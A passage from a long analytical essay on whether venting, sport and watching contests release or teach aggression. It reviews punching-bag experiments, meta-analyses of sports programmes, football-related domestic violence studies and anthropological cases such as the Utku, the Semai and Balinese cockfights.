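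This contradicts the common advice to imagine an enemy's face on a pillow and hit it. It is less clear that punching made the students more aggressive. Those who had thought about fitness hit the bag more often than the other punching group (128 times on average, against 112), yet their aggression did not differ significantly from that group's or the quiet group's. Bushman nevertheless concludes that hitting a bag can increase aggression even in people who are thinking about something else. The fitness group was more aggressive than the quiet group by about 0.17 standard deviations, but chance could have produced that difference. Bushman calculated that he would have needed 400 students in each group to reliably detect a difference as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and he had 200.

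The experiment also lacked a group that sat quietly and thought about the critic. Brooding is known to increase aggression without any punching. In *Chewing on It Can Chew You Up*, Bushman, Bonacci and colleagues provoked people and had some of them brood about it for 25 minutes. Those people were later more aggressive toward a clumsy assistant than people who had been distracted. In the 2002 experiment, hitting the punching bag may therefore have added little to the effect of brooding.

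Researchers have scored the noise game in at least 13 ways, and the choice can change the size and statistical significance of a result. The game is also a competition, so some players may choose loud blasts to distract an opponent rather than to hurt him. Bushman reports the same pattern for both loudness and duration. He also found it in the first round, before anyone had received a blast, so retaliation within the game can't explain it.

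After reading the insult, the students rated ten activities, including playing solitaire, watching a comedy and hitting a punching bag. Only 6 percent of the men and 1 percent of the women put the punching bag first. If an insult creates pressure for an aggressive outlet, more of them might have wanted one, though they may have felt the pressure and seen no point in hitting a bag.

Some therapists would say that these experiments do not test catharsis. According to *Psychological Self-Help*, researchers have used the word for almost any expression of emotion, and hitting a bag while thinking about a rude student is far from what Freud meant by it. This objection is a fair defence of psychotherapy, in which patients may come to understand an old injury. It does not support sport as an outlet, because a boxing gym has no therapist and offers much the same activity as Bushman's laboratory.

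### What 154 studies show together

Kjærvik and Bushman (2024), in *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, pooled the results of 154 studies with 10,189 participants. They compared activities meant to calm the body, such as meditation and deep breathing, with activities that excite it, such as jogging or hitting a bag.

Calming activities reduced anger and aggression by an average of 0.63 standard deviations (g = −0.63, 95 percent confidence interval −0.82 to −0.43, roughly the range of averages compatible with the data). Arousing activities had an average effect close to zero (g = −0.02, interval −0.13 to 0.09). Their average effect on aggression alone was −0.11, which was also compatible with no effect. Whether the arousing activity was itself aggressive made no difference.

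These averages conceal large differences between activities. In the table, one study can contribute several results.

| Activity | g | 95% interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jogging | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.42 | 17 |
| Martial arts | −0.01 | −0.08 to 0.07 | 26 |
| Weight training | −0.04 | −0.16 to 0.08 | 15 |
| Walking | −0.07 | −0.45 to 0.30 | 10 |
| Punching or kicking an object | −0.13 | −0.30 to 0.03 | 7 |
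| Aerobic exercise | −0.29 | −0.53 to −0.05 | 22 |
| Physical education classes | −0.30 | −0.49 to −0.12 | 13 |
| Ball sports | −0.36 | −0.67 to −0.05 | 7 |

Ball sports such as soccer and volleyball were associated with less anger, and jogging with more. Martial arts made no difference, and punching or kicking things had no clear effect, although the drive-discharge model predicts that the activities most like fighting will help most. Kjærvik and Bushman suggest that ball games and classes help because they are playful. In VCU Magazine's *Anger mismanagement*, Kjærvik gave another possible reason, that these activities tend to be social. Arousing activities did reduce anger when people did them in groups (g = −0.18) but not when they did them alone (g = 0.15).

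The result for ball sports rests on only seven estimates, and Kjærvik and Bushman advise caution about any activity with fewer than ten. When they broke down the studies of arousing activities by type of activity, they also found considerable signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and leave out dull ones. The jogging result is also uncertain because its interval runs from a trivial increase in anger to an enormous one.

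The effect of arousing activities on anger also varied with the setting and design of the studies. These activities lowered anger in natural settings such as schools (−0.17) and seemed to raise it in laboratories (0.26, though the interval just includes zero). They lowered anger in studies that compared the same people before and after the activity (−0.18), but not in studies that compared one group with another (0.08). Before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence because people's anger may have fallen for some other reason, so some of the apparent benefit of exercise may come from the study design.

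*Chilling Out Rather Than Blowing Off Steam Is a Better Way*, the authors' public summary republished by the International Society for Research on Aggression (ISRA), goes further than their figures when it states that "venting anger increased anger and aggression." In the pooled data, punching or kicking objects was associated with slightly less anger, and the difference could easily be due to chance. VCU Magazine more accurately reports that such activities neither reduced nor inflamed anger. The same article quotes Kjærvik as saying that catharsis has "never been shown to work in research", which overlooks Doob and Wood's experiment and others like it that found less aggression, although critics can dispute what those experiments mean.

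Most participants were not angry to begin with, which is the biggest limitation of this evidence for deciding between the two models. Researchers had provoked people beforehand in only 23 of the 146 results for arousing activities. The average for those 23 was −0.07, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.20, so a modest benefit and a modest harm are both possible. This may not matter for Lorenz's theory, since he thought aggression builds up without provocation, but testing the idea that frustration creates the pressure requires frustrated participants.

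The evidence for calming down has the same gap. Calming activities had an effect of −0.68 in unprovoked people but only −0.22 in provoked people, with an interval that just reaches zero. Kjærvik and Bushman write that these activities worked even after provocation, which is a generous reading. The benefit also appeared mainly in self-reports. When parents, teachers or others did the rating, the average effect was −0.10 and not significant. Someone who has spent eight weeks learning to meditate may expect to be less angry and answer the questionnaire accordingly.

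Self-reports also account for 138 of the 146 results in the other half of the review. Even the figures for aggression often come from questionnaires with items such as "Given enough provocation, I may hit another person." The answers are informative, but they don't record how often respondents hit anyone.

The review also does not test retaliation, because it sorted activities by their effects on the body and not by whom they hurt. It does not test whether beating a rival in a contest makes people less inclined to harm that rival, or whether people who lose their usual outlet become violent. When VCU Magazine profiled Kjærvik, she was working on a meta-analysis of retaliation but did not yet have results.

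### When aggression has achieved its aim

In a 2012 review, "A Goal Model of Catharsis", Markus Denzler and Jens Förster proposed a way to reconcile the conflicting experiments. They start from research on goals in general. Someone looking for their keys notices anything key-shaped, and stops noticing once they find the keys. Similarly, aggressive thoughts come easily to a person who wants revenge, and subside once they get it. Aggression that does not achieve its aim leaves the thoughts active or strengthens them.

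On this account, what reduces aggression is success. Punching a bag does nothing to a rude critic, so it should not help. An apology might, even though the person who receives it has done nothing aggressive. The three explanations of why people hold back make different predictions about the angry person's later aggression toward the annoyer:

| What happens after the insult | Discharge | Guilt | Goal achieved |
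|---|---|---|---|
| The angry person hurts the annoyer | Falls | Falls | Falls, if the score is settled |
| Somebody else hurts the annoyer | No change | Little change | Falls |
| The angry person hurts a stranger | Falls | Falls | No change |
| The angry person hits a bag | Falls | No change | No change |
| The annoyer apologizes | No change | May fall | Falls |

Doob and Wood's result for people who only watched fits the goal account best, though a defender of catharsis could say that watching aggression also discharges it. The punching-bag experiments count against discharge. Konečni and Doob's finding about shocking someone other than the insulter is hard for the goal account to explain, since hurting a stranger does not avenge an insult, but guilt could explain it. No single explanation covers all of the experiments, and none has to, because people may hold back for different reasons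 in different situations.

In 2009, Gollwitzer and Denzler tested what people seek from revenge. They found that aggressive thoughts subsided after revenge only when the offender showed that he understood why it had happened; seeing him suffer was not enough. If that is right, people who want revenge are trying to send the offender a message, and an outlet that doesn't convey it to him will leave them unsatisfied.

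Spector, Penner and Hawkins (1975), in *The Effects of Thwarting of Aggression on Subsequent Aggression*, angered some of their male students and then stopped some students from retaliating, either for a good reason or arbitrarily. Aggression after an arbitrary refusal lasted at least a day, much longer than a raised pulse would. A store of undischarged aggression would explain this, but so would an unmet goal or a new grievance over the refusal.

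Defenders of the goal account, like those of its rivals, can explain away contrary results. If someone remains aggressive after taking revenge, a defender can say that revenge was not the real aim, so researchers need to establish the aim before they measure aggression. Other psychologists also need to test the account, because a journal retracted a different paper by Förster and Denzler, published in 2012 and about creativity, over doubts about its data.

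Even successful revenge may lead to more aggression later. The goal account explains why someone might leave an enemy alone after taking revenge, but it does not imply that the same person will be slower to retaliate against the next enemy, particularly if the first revenge felt good.

### The pleasure of revenge

Bushman agrees with Berkowitz that the relief people get from aggression can encourage more of it, and says in ScienceAlert's *Venting Doesn't Reduce Anger, But Something Else Does, Says Study* that any good feeling from venting "actually reinforces aggression." The 2024 meta-analysis did not measure this effect, but other studies have tried to.

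In 2013 Konrad Bresin and Kathryn Gordon let people respond with verbal aggression either to someone who had criticized them or to someone neutral. They measured anger before and after, then tested whether people whose anger had fallen were more likely to be aggressive later. GoodTherapy's *The Cathartic Effect of Aggression* reports that the results supported both the researchers' predictions and catharsis theory. If so, retaliation can relieve anger in the short run but make aggression more common in the long run, and each model would be right about a different period. But people who get relief from aggression may differ from others in temperament, which could explain why they are more aggressive later.

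In 2001, Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips tested whether angry people attack others to improve their own mood. They gave some participants a pill that they falsely said would freeze their mood for a while. Participants they had persuaded that venting works responded more aggressively than others to insulting criticism, unless they had taken the pill. People who habitually vent their anger showed much the same pattern. Much of this aggression therefore seems to have been an attempt to feel better, since it fell when people thought nothing could improve their mood.

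People were less aggressive when they wrongly believed a pill had frozen their mood, which fits a learned habit better than a build-up of pressure. The pill should not have relieved any pressure, and the insult was just as rude. The result shows that people expected to feel better after attacking the critic, not that they would have.

Brain imaging suggests that punishing a cheat can be rewarding at the moment of decision. In 2004 Dominique de Quervain and colleagues scanned men just after another player had betrayed their trust in a game played for money. The dorsal striatum, a region involved in reward, became more active when the men could fine the cheat than when they could impose only a symbolic punishment. Men with more activity in this region also paid more of their own money to punish. The activity may reflect anticipated satisfaction, but the scans could not show how the men felt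 later.

In experiments published in 2008, Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert measured how people felt after a game in which one player took advantage of the rest. Those who could punish this player expected to feel better for it, but they ended up feeling worse than people who had no chance to punish, and they kept thinking about the culprit. The others apparently found it easier to move on. People who take revenge do not find out how they would have felt if they had let the matter go, so they may go on believing that revenge helped.

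## What playing and watching contests does to aggression

Punching a bag for two minutes in a laboratory is only slightly like playing a sport. A boy on a school football team practises for months under a coach, makes friends and learns what the other players admire. To find out how playing a sport affects aggression, researchers have compared athletes with non-athletes and put children into sports programmes. They have also checked police records after big games, because far more people watch contests than play in them.

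### Why comparing athletes with other people misleads

The simplest kind of study gives the same questionnaire to athletes and non-athletes. Çemç, Madak and colleagues (2025), in *Aggression in crime and sports*, did this in Türkiye with 203 amateur combat athletes, 329 men who did not do combat sports, and 363 men in prison for intentionally injuring someone. They used the Buss-Perry Aggression Questionnaire, in which people rate how well 29 statements about anger, hostility and fighting describe them. By this measure, the prisoners were by far the least aggressive, averaging 61.4, compared with 76.8 for the athletes and 74.2 for the other free men.

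The prisoners may have wanted to appear reformed, even though the forms did not ask for names. They were also on average 11 years older than the athletes. Çemç and colleagues conclude that sport and other organized activities in prison can reduce aggression, but they did not compare prisoners who took part in such activities with those who did not. Men who had been in custody longer scored slightly lower, but time in custody explained only about 1 percent of the variation in scores.

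Even honest answers would not show whether a sport changes aggression, because people choose their sports. A boy who likes fighting may take up boxing, and worried parents may send an unruly son to judo. *Aggression Dimensions Among Athletes Practising Martial Arts and Combat Sports* (Kostorz and Sas-Nowosielski, 2021), a study in Poland, found that people who practised aikido, capoeira or a local martial art were less hostile than wrestlers, fencers and athletes in judo, taekwondo and karate, by about half a standard deviation. The training may have caused this difference, or less hostile people may have chosen those martial arts. If training caused it, the difference should grow over the years, but people who had trained for more than five years did not differ significantly from those who had trained for less. (The comparison combined both kinds of training, so opposite effects could have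 cancelled out.) Only 219 of the more than 550 questionnaires handed out could be analysed, so the results may also depend on who replied.

Dropout can also make a sport seem to reduce aggression. Çemç and colleagues cite a study by T. A. Nosanchuk in which martial arts students with higher belts were less aggressive. Suppose that 100 people take up karate, and that half of them score 80 on an aggression questionnaire and half score 60, for an average of 70. If 40 of the more aggressive beginners quit because they dislike taking orders, the 60 who stay will average about 63, even though nobody's score has changed.

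### Sports programmes for children and teenagers

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by deciding who gets to play, ideally at random, and measuring aggression before and after. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of sports intervention on aggression in children and adolescents*, reviewed 15 studies of sports programmes and pooled the nine that had usable results for aggression, with 1,632 participants. Two years later, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of sports interventions on aggressive behavior among adolescents*, pooled ten. The table gives the standardized effect sizes and 95 percent confidence intervals from both reviews, with negative values meaning less aggression, hostility or anger. (Wang's team counted reductions as positive, so the signs here are reversed.)

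| Outcome | Yang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression, all programmes | −0.37 (−0.69 to −0.06) | −0.46 (−1.16 to 0.24) |
| Aggression, non-contact sports | −0.65 (−1.17 to −0.13) | −0.77 (−2.11 to 0.57) |
| Aggression, contact sports | −0.15 (−0.55 to 0.25) | −0.14 (−0.86 to 0.58) |
| Hostility | −0.29 (−0.41 to −0.17) | −0.29 (−0.45 to −0.13) |
| Anger | −0.26 (−0.56 to 0.03) | −0.32 (−0.84 to 0.19) |

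Yang's team concluded that sport reduces aggression, while Wang's team found no significant effect. Yet Wang's later review has the larger average effect, and nine of its ten studies are also in Yang's review. The tenth tested water gymnastics on 24 Egyptian preschoolers, and Wang's team rated it as having a serious risk of bias.

The reviews disagree mainly about how certain the average is. Both teams assumed that some programmes work better than others, so they had to estimate how much the true effects vary. Yang's team used a standard method that treats this estimate as exact, which tends to make the interval too narrow when there are few studies and their results differ widely. Wang's team used the Hartung–Knapp adjustment, which calculates the standard error from how widely the results scatter around their average and, with ten studies, multiplies it by 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96.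 Yang's interval extends about 0.32 on either side of the average, and Wang's extends 0.70. The wider interval is probably more realistic.

The earlier result also loses statistical significance if any one of four of its studies is left out. One of the four tested a yoga and mindfulness course on 30 girls in Iran, who made up 2 percent of the participants. Without that study, the average effect shrinks from −0.37 to −0.23. Wang and colleagues found signs of publication bias (p = 0.013).

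Yang and colleagues recommend that schools choose non-contact sports, because only those had a significant effect. But that does not show that the effects of contact and non-contact sports differ. The average effects are 0.50 apart, and the published intervals imply a 95 percent range for that difference from about 1.16 in favour of non-contact sports to 0.16 in favour of contact sports. Wang's team found a similar difference, with even more uncertainty.

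The categories are also rough. The non-contact group includes the yoga course and an Israeli after-school programme in which children spent two of their five hours a week on martial arts. More than half of the group's participants came from the Israeli study. The contact group includes an Italian experiment that compared play-fighting lessons with volleyball lessons. Leaving it out barely changes the overall average, so the play-fighters' aggression must have fallen by roughly the average amount relative to classmates playing a non-contact sport, and physical contact did not seem to be harmful there.

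These figures fit neither model well. If sport drained aggression, the sports most like fighting should have reduced it most, and there is no sign that they did. Contact sports also did not clearly make children more aggressive, though a simple version of the culture-pattern model predicts that they would.

Programmes shorter than six months had a large average effect (−0.99), while longer ones had almost none (−0.08). Yang and colleagues suggest that a little sport releases the aggressive impulse, which then rises again as the exercise accumulates. None of the studies tested this explanation, and it fits poorly with the drive-discharge model, in which a regular outlet should keep the impulse low. The short programmes had only 427 participants in total. Children who have just finished a new and enjoyable course may also describe themselves more favourably than children who have been attending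 for eight months.

The most consistent finding is a fall in hostility, meaning resentment and suspicion of other people. Both reviews report a small effect of −0.29, based on the same five studies that measured hostility. Those studies largely agree, though most relied on self-reports. The fall is easier to explain by what children learn about one another on a team than by the release of energy, since a child can be exhausted and still think that everyone is against him. Some comparison groups received no programme, so attention from a friendly adult may also have helped.

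### Football players, wrestlers and their friends

Adults design and supervise these programmes to improve children's behaviour, whereas ordinary school teams exist mainly to win. In *Unnecessary roughness*, Kreager (2007) used a national survey of American adolescents to test whether boys who played on school teams got into more serious fights. The sample included 6,397 boys at 120 schools, according to *Sports machismo may be cue to male teen violence* (2008), a press release from Penn State, where Kreager taught sociology.

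Football players and wrestlers were over 40 percent more likely than non-athletes to get into a serious fight. Baseball and basketball players were not, and tennis players were less likely to fight. The drive-discharge model predicts the opposite pattern.

Wrestlers and football players might have been more violent to begin with. In Pacific Standard's *Gridiron Violence Off the Field*, Kreager said that earlier violence explained most of the difference for wrestlers but only a little of it for football players. Boys who fight tend to take up wrestling, whereas football players seem to fight more even than other boys with similar histories. Coaches under pressure to win may add to the effect by picking aggressive players.

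Once Kreager took into account how many of a boy's friends played football, playing it himself no longer predicted fighting. A boy whose friends all played football had an estimated 45 percent chance of getting into a serious fight, compared with about 37 percent for similar boys with no football-playing friends and about 25 percent for those whose friends all played tennis.

A boy who never plays football can't release aggression or practise tackling on the field, so if having football players as friends makes him more likely to fight, he is probably learning what they admire. Kreager suggested to Pacific Standard that such boys may fight to prove that they belong, since they can't prove it by playing. But boys choose their friends as well as their sports, and one who likes fighting may seek out football players. To settle this, an experiment would have to assign friends at random, which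 is difficult, though researchers sometimes come close by studying randomly assigned roommates.

Inger Endresen and Dan Olweus followed several hundred boys in Norway for two years, starting when they were about 11 to 13, and published the results in 2005. They studied boxing, wrestling, weightlifting and Asian martial arts, which they called power sports. Boys who took up these sports became more antisocial outside them. *Articles of 2006* (2006), a column on the boxing website The Sweet Science, lists skipping school, shoplifting and picking fights among the changes.

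The researchers measured the boys repeatedly, so they could see whether the bad behaviour came before or after the sport. This makes the study better evidence than a single survey, although boys who start boxing at 12 may already be changing in ways that would have led to trouble anyway. The sports also included weightlifting, in which boys have no opponent and practise no attacks. If weightlifting leads to shoplifting, which isn't aggression, the likely cause is the company and the attitudes in the gym. Endresen and Olweus also thought these were partly to blame.

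### The same kicks with different lessons

If the company and the attitudes matter, changing what a coach teaches should change the result even when the physical training stays much the same. In *Martial Arts Training*, Trulson (1986) tested this with 34 boys aged 13 to 17 whose personality test scores fit the profile of juvenile delinquents. He divided them into three groups matched for age, social background and test scores, and each group met for an hour three times a week for six months.

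One group learned traditional taekwondo, a Korean martial art. Each session began and ended with meditation and included kicks, punches, sparring and a short lecture on respect, patience, responsibility and honour. A second group learned only sparring and self-defence, with the same kind of warm-up exercises. The third played basketball and football and went jogging. One man taught all three groups, and the person who tested the boys did not know which group each boy was in.

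| Group | Aggressiveness before | Aggressiveness after |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional taekwondo | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Fighting techniques only | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| Other sports | 3.9 | 3.1 (not significant) |

All three groups exercised for the same number of hours, so if exertion drained aggression, all three should have become less aggressive. Trulson did list the use of "excess energy" among his reasons for the success of traditional training, but the boys who learned only to fight also sparred and did calisthenics, and their scores nearly doubled. The result also counts against the view that practising combat is enough to make people violent, because the boys in the traditional group practised it too. Unlike the boys who learned only to fight, they also meditated, heard lectures and pledged to use their skills only in defence.

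This result would be very important if it were reliable, but there are reasons to doubt it. The published group sizes of 15, 11 and 9 add up to 35 boys, not 34. Trulson recruited the boys through clubs in several states but says one instructor trained them all, without explaining how. The changes are also suspiciously large. On a scale of responsibility where the average for high school boys is 10.4, the traditional group rose from 5.2 to 15.0 in six months. The instructor knew what he was teaching each group and may have treated the boys differently in other ways.

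Each kind of training also had only one group. Boys who train together influence one another, so a single bully among the 11 who learned only to fight could have made the whole group more aggressive. The experiment in effect compared three groups rather than 34 independent boys. Trulson retested ten of the boys more than a year later. The four from the traditional group no longer fitted the delinquent profile, and the other six still did. This result is encouraging, but ten boys are too few to establish a lasting effect.

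Yang and colleagues also describe later studies with less dramatic results. In Israel, boys at schools for at-risk youths took either martial arts classes or ordinary physical education for six months. Aggression rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.85). In Sweden, researchers followed 113 students of two combat sports for five months. Aggression rose slightly among those training in mixed martial arts, which allows punches and kicks, and fell among those training in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a grappling sport. The students had chosen their own sport, so the difference may reflect the kind of person each sport attracts, but it is further evidence that combat sports don't all have the same effect.

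Exertion may still improve how people feel. In a German experiment from the same review, students who used a rowing machine alone for five minutes felt less aggressive afterward than students who did a combat exercise alone for three. This fits the pooled laboratory research on venting, in which punching or kicking things had no clear benefit. But the result covers only feelings just after a single session and does not show how the students would have treated someone who annoyed them the next day.

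A better version of Trulson's experiment would randomly assign many clubs to teach sparring with the lectures, sparring alone, or the lectures alone. If the lectures reduce aggression on their own, a school could leave out the sparring. But they may work only when they come from someone the boys respect as a fighter, in which case the sparring would be worth keeping.

### Watching a game

Lorenz and Nisbet hoped that sport would help spectators as well as players. Jeffrey Goldstein and Robert Arms tested this idea at an Army–Navy football game and published the results in 1971. They gave a hostility questionnaire to some men before the game and to others afterward. The men they asked afterward were more hostile, whichever team they supported. Goldstein and Arms did the same at a gymnastics meet, where hostility did not rise significantly.

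The gymnastics meet was a useful comparison because it was also a contest with a crowd, but the two events may have attracted different people. The most committed football fans are mostly young men. *Football Fan Aggression* cites a survey of 246 Italian "ultras", or fanatical supporters, in which 83 percent were men and only 3 percent were over 30. The men who agreed to answer questions after the football game may also have differed from those who agreed beforehand. Goldstein and Arms measured hostility, not whether anyone later became violent.

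Card and Dahl (2010), in *Family Violence and Football*, studied police reports of men attacking their wives or girlfriends at home on Sundays during the American professional football season. They matched reports from 763 agencies with the games of six teams between 1995 and 2006.

Card and Dahl compared wins with losses among games with the same betting odds, because a team that often loses may come from a place with more unemployment or more drinking. Betting odds predict results well without favouring either side. Among games with the same odds, the result is therefore close to a weighted coin toss and should be unrelated to anything else about the city that day.

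They expected the surprise to matter more than the result itself. Suppose a quarrel has some chance *h* of turning violent when football has no influence, and the local team has a probability *p* of winning. In their model, the result changes that chance as follows:

after a loss: *h* + α*p*

after a win: *h* − β(1 − *p*)

Here α measures how strongly men react to disappointment, and β how strongly they react to a pleasant surprise. If the team has a 70 percent chance of winning, a loss adds 0.7α, while a win subtracts only 0.3β because most fans expected it. Card and Dahl assumed that α is larger than β, since people generally mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

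When the local team lost a game it was expected to win by four points or more, violence rose by about 10 percent, about a third of the increase on a major holiday such as the Fourth of July. Losses in games expected to be close had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Unexpected wins did not reduce violence.

The timing supports the explanation. For games that began at 1 p.m., the increase came between 3 and 6 p.m., when those games ended. For games that began at 4 p.m., it came between 6 and 9 p.m. The effect was also larger when the team lost to a traditional rival (20 percent) than when it lost to another opponent (8 percent).

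Card and Dahl found that violence after the game rose by about 0.3 percent for each additional percentage point of households watching. If watching combat drained aggression, violence should have fallen whoever won. The rise after an upset loss is easier to explain by frustration. That rise provides little evidence about learning, because the men saw much the same tackling whether their team won or lost.

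*'Family Violence and Football' at 15*, an update by Collins (2026), covers 16 teams from 2000 to 2024 and finds no significant effect of unexpected losses. However, the main estimate is so imprecise that an increase of 10 percent would still be compatible with the data. The summary table also implies that teams favoured by more than four points lost about 76 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent in Card and Dahl's data. Bookmakers' favourites do not lose that often, so the update may have misclassified many games.

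Other research that Collins reviews suggests the effect depends on circumstances. In Glasgow, domestic violence rose sharply around matches between rival football clubs whatever the result, and unexpected losses made no difference. A 2026 study by Arnesen and Matsuzawa found that unexpected losses in American football raised violence by about 10 percent in states that had legalized online sports betting, but not in other states, perhaps because some men had also lost money on the game.

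Bertoli found evidence against Lorenz's hope that sport between nations would make governments less aggressive. Countries that narrowly qualified for football's World Cup between 1958 and 2010 went on to start significantly more military disputes than countries that narrowly missed out, though the two groups had been about equally aggressive before. The comparison covered 142 cases in which, Dartmouth reports, no more than two points decided the outcome. The difference was especially large where football was the most popular sport, and Bertoli attributes it to a surge of nationalism.

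### When people are too busy to be violent

Some contests and shows reduce violence for a while. In a 2009 study of the United States, Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna compared weekends when violent films drew large audiences with weekends when they did not. Assaults fell on the evenings when more people watched violent films.

Assaults may have fallen during the films because people sitting in a cinema have little opportunity to start a fight elsewhere, even though the fall looks like catharsis. Violent films also attract many young men, who commit a large share of assaults. Lack of opportunity is a weaker explanation for why assaults stayed low after the films had ended. Dahl and DellaVigna thought this was mainly because people who spend the evening at the cinema drink less than people who spend it in a bar. On this account, the films reduced violence by changing how people spent their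 time, without changing anyone's willingness to hurt others.

Domestic abuse can rise once the distraction of a football match ends. Ivandić, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Football, alcohol, and domestic abuse*, matched eight years of police calls in Greater Manchester, England, with the times of major matches. Domestic abuse fell during the two hours of play, then rose to a peak about ten hours after the match. LSE's *Alcohol not emotions responsible for domestic abuse rise after football matches*, which describes an earlier version of the study, puts the fall at 5 percent and the later peak at about 8.5 percent above average.

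The rise came mainly from men who had been drinking, and it was strongest after early matches, which leave more of the day for drinking. LSE reports no rise when matches began after 7 p.m. For early matches and men who had been drinking, the later increase was larger than the fall during play, so the matches led to more abuse overall. Unexpected results made no difference, unlike in Card and Dahl's study. If watching the match had discharged aggression, abuse should have been at its lowest for the day in the hours afterwards.

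The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to public policy, suggests that men may commit less abuse during matches because they are distracted or away from their partners. It also cites research in which reports of domestic abuse rose by 38 percent when England's national team lost and by 26 percent when it won or drew. Since reports rose even when England didn't lose, disappointment can't be the whole explanation.

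To see why the timing of violence matters, suppose a city normally has 20 assaults between 8 and 10 p.m. and another 20 between 10 p.m. and midnight. One evening, a televised boxing match keeps some of the likely attackers occupied until 10.

| What the match does | 8 to 10 p.m. | 10 p.m. to midnight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Keeps people busy | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Keeps people busy and delays some assaults | 16 | 24 | 40 |
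| Keeps people busy and discharges aggression | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Keeps people busy and reduces drinking | 16 | 16 | 32 |

Counting assaults only during the match would give the same result in the last four rows. Counting them until midnight would separate three of the possibilities, but discharge and reduced drinking would still look alike. To tell these two apart, police would also have to record whether the attackers had been drinking, as the Manchester police did. If assaults after the match fall just as much among people who drank their usual amount, reduced drinking cannot explain the fall.

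Another test would be to compare a boxing match with a comedy that should keep the same kind of young men busy for the same two hours. The drive-discharge model predicts that violence will fall further after the boxing, while time displacement predicts no difference. The comparison works only if the two audiences are similar and drink about the same amount, so it would be best to assign people to one or the other at random.

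The most direct test would measure how people respond to the same provocation after the event, when they can again do harm. Researchers could randomly assign teenagers who sign up for an evening club to boxing, table tennis or a waiting list, with both sports held at the same hours. Police and school records could show whether violence fell only during those hours or on other days as well. On a day without training, the researchers could insult each teenager in the same way and then have them play a harmless version of the noise-blast game. If the boxers were as ready to retaliate as the teenagers on the waiting list, but had been in fewer fights on club nights, the club would have kept them busy without discharging an aggressive drive. If they retaliated less than both other groups, something about the boxing would have made them less aggressive, and the next step would be to test whether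 the punching or the coach was responsible.

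## When contests contain violence

Sparring may make teenage boys more or less aggressive depending on what else their instructor teaches, so combative contests probably have no single effect. Heelas argued that an aggressive display releases anger in some circumstances and teaches aggression in others, and he proposed ways to tell which is happening.

### Signs of release and signs of teaching

Heelas took his criteria mainly from laboratory research and applied them to customs that anthropologists had described.

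| What to look at | Suggests release | Suggests teaching |
|---|---|---|
| What comes before the display | People are frustrated or worked up | People are already aggressive in other settings |
| Everyday norms | The display contradicts them | The display continues them |
| How the display presents aggression | As something people may do here, without praising it | As admirable or justified |
| What comes after | People calm down and do less harm | People are more worked up or do more harm |

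He relied most on everyday norms, because anthropologists seldom measure anger or later violence. If a people has one violent custom but remains gentle in everything else, they presumably aren't learning violence from it and must practise it for some other reason.

Heelas wanted more measurements, although even good ones can mislead because guilt or a falling pulse can be mistaken for release. Peter Marsh had claimed in 1978 that young football hooligans work off their aggression in ritual confrontations at matches. To test this, Heelas suggested comparing how violent fans were after a match and after a postponement. He also suggested tracking their arousal by collecting urine from stadium latrines and later from fans' homes. He had no such data for the three peoples he discussed.

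### Dogs, tigers and cockfights

The Utku, a small Inuit group in the Canadian Arctic, expect adults to stay calm whatever happens. Jean Briggs, an anthropologist who lived with them in the 1960s, saw them beat chained dogs with boots, rocks, hammers and frozen fish, and enjoy it. Their word *qiquq* meant clogged up and also described someone close to tears or hostility. They also believed that a man who never lost his temper might kill if he ever did. Heelas concludes that beating dogs released anger that the Utku could not show to one another. He doubts that they were only disciplining the dogs, since they injured animals they needed.

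Inuttiaq, the head of the household Briggs lived in, fits the drive-discharge explanation. According to The History of Emotions Blog's *What is anger?*, he beat his dogs violently but was a model of restraint with people. His wife said he was the only parent she knew who never lost his temper with his children. But a man who had learned that he may hit dogs but not people would behave the same way. It would be more informative to know whether Utku men who often beat their dogs were gentler at home than men who seldom did.

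Dog-beating may also contradict Utku norms less than Heelas thinks. As hunters, the Inuit associate violence against animals with food and life, according to Peaceful Societies. The Balinese also treat their dogs cruelly, which Geertz (2005) connects in *Deep play* with their horror of anything animal-like. Cruelty to dogs can therefore come from beliefs about animals rather than unexpressed anger. Heelas argues that Utku sayings about anger must have some basis in experience, but people can be wrong about anger. In Bushman's experiments, students who had read that venting works were more aggressive after hitting a punching bag.

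The Semai of Malaysia do not tolerate aggression in any setting. They call an unsatisfied desire *pehunan*, and believe it puts a person in danger from tigers and spirits. A man whose neighbour refuses him food therefore becomes afraid, and looks for protective spells and charms. Robarchek (1977), in *Frustration, Aggression, and the Nonviolent Semai*, adds that the Semai try to prevent this danger by being generous. They also try to keep appointments, because they think a person kept waiting is open to attack by an evil spirit. Peaceful Societies reports that Semai children learn to fear strong emotion itself.

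If the Semai were storing aggression, they might have become very violent once they were allowed to fight. Some writers claimed this happened in the 1950s, when the colonial government recruited Semai men to fight communist insurgents. Robarchek and Dentan (1987), in *Blood drunkenness and the Bloodthirsty Semai*, reject the story as a myth. The Semai are therefore a strong case against the idea that frustration always creates a need for an aggressive outlet.

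In Bali, men tie steel spurs four or five inches long to the legs of cocks and bet on which bird will kill the other. In an essay first published in 1972, Geertz describes the fights as explosions of fury among people who usually avoid open conflict, which suggests that the fights release aggression. But the fights also follow the rivalries of village life. Men feel obliged to back a kinsman's bird, and enemies who no longer speak bet heavily against each other. The fights may therefore teach aggression as well. Heelas thinks they do both, relieving some frustration at the time and encouraging aggression in the long run.

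Whether the cockfight matches everyday Balinese norms thus depends on which norms an anthropologist chooses, because Balinese manners forbid open conflict while Balinese society encourages competition for prestige. Geertz thought that the main function of the fights was "neither to assuage social passions nor to heighten them", but to display them.

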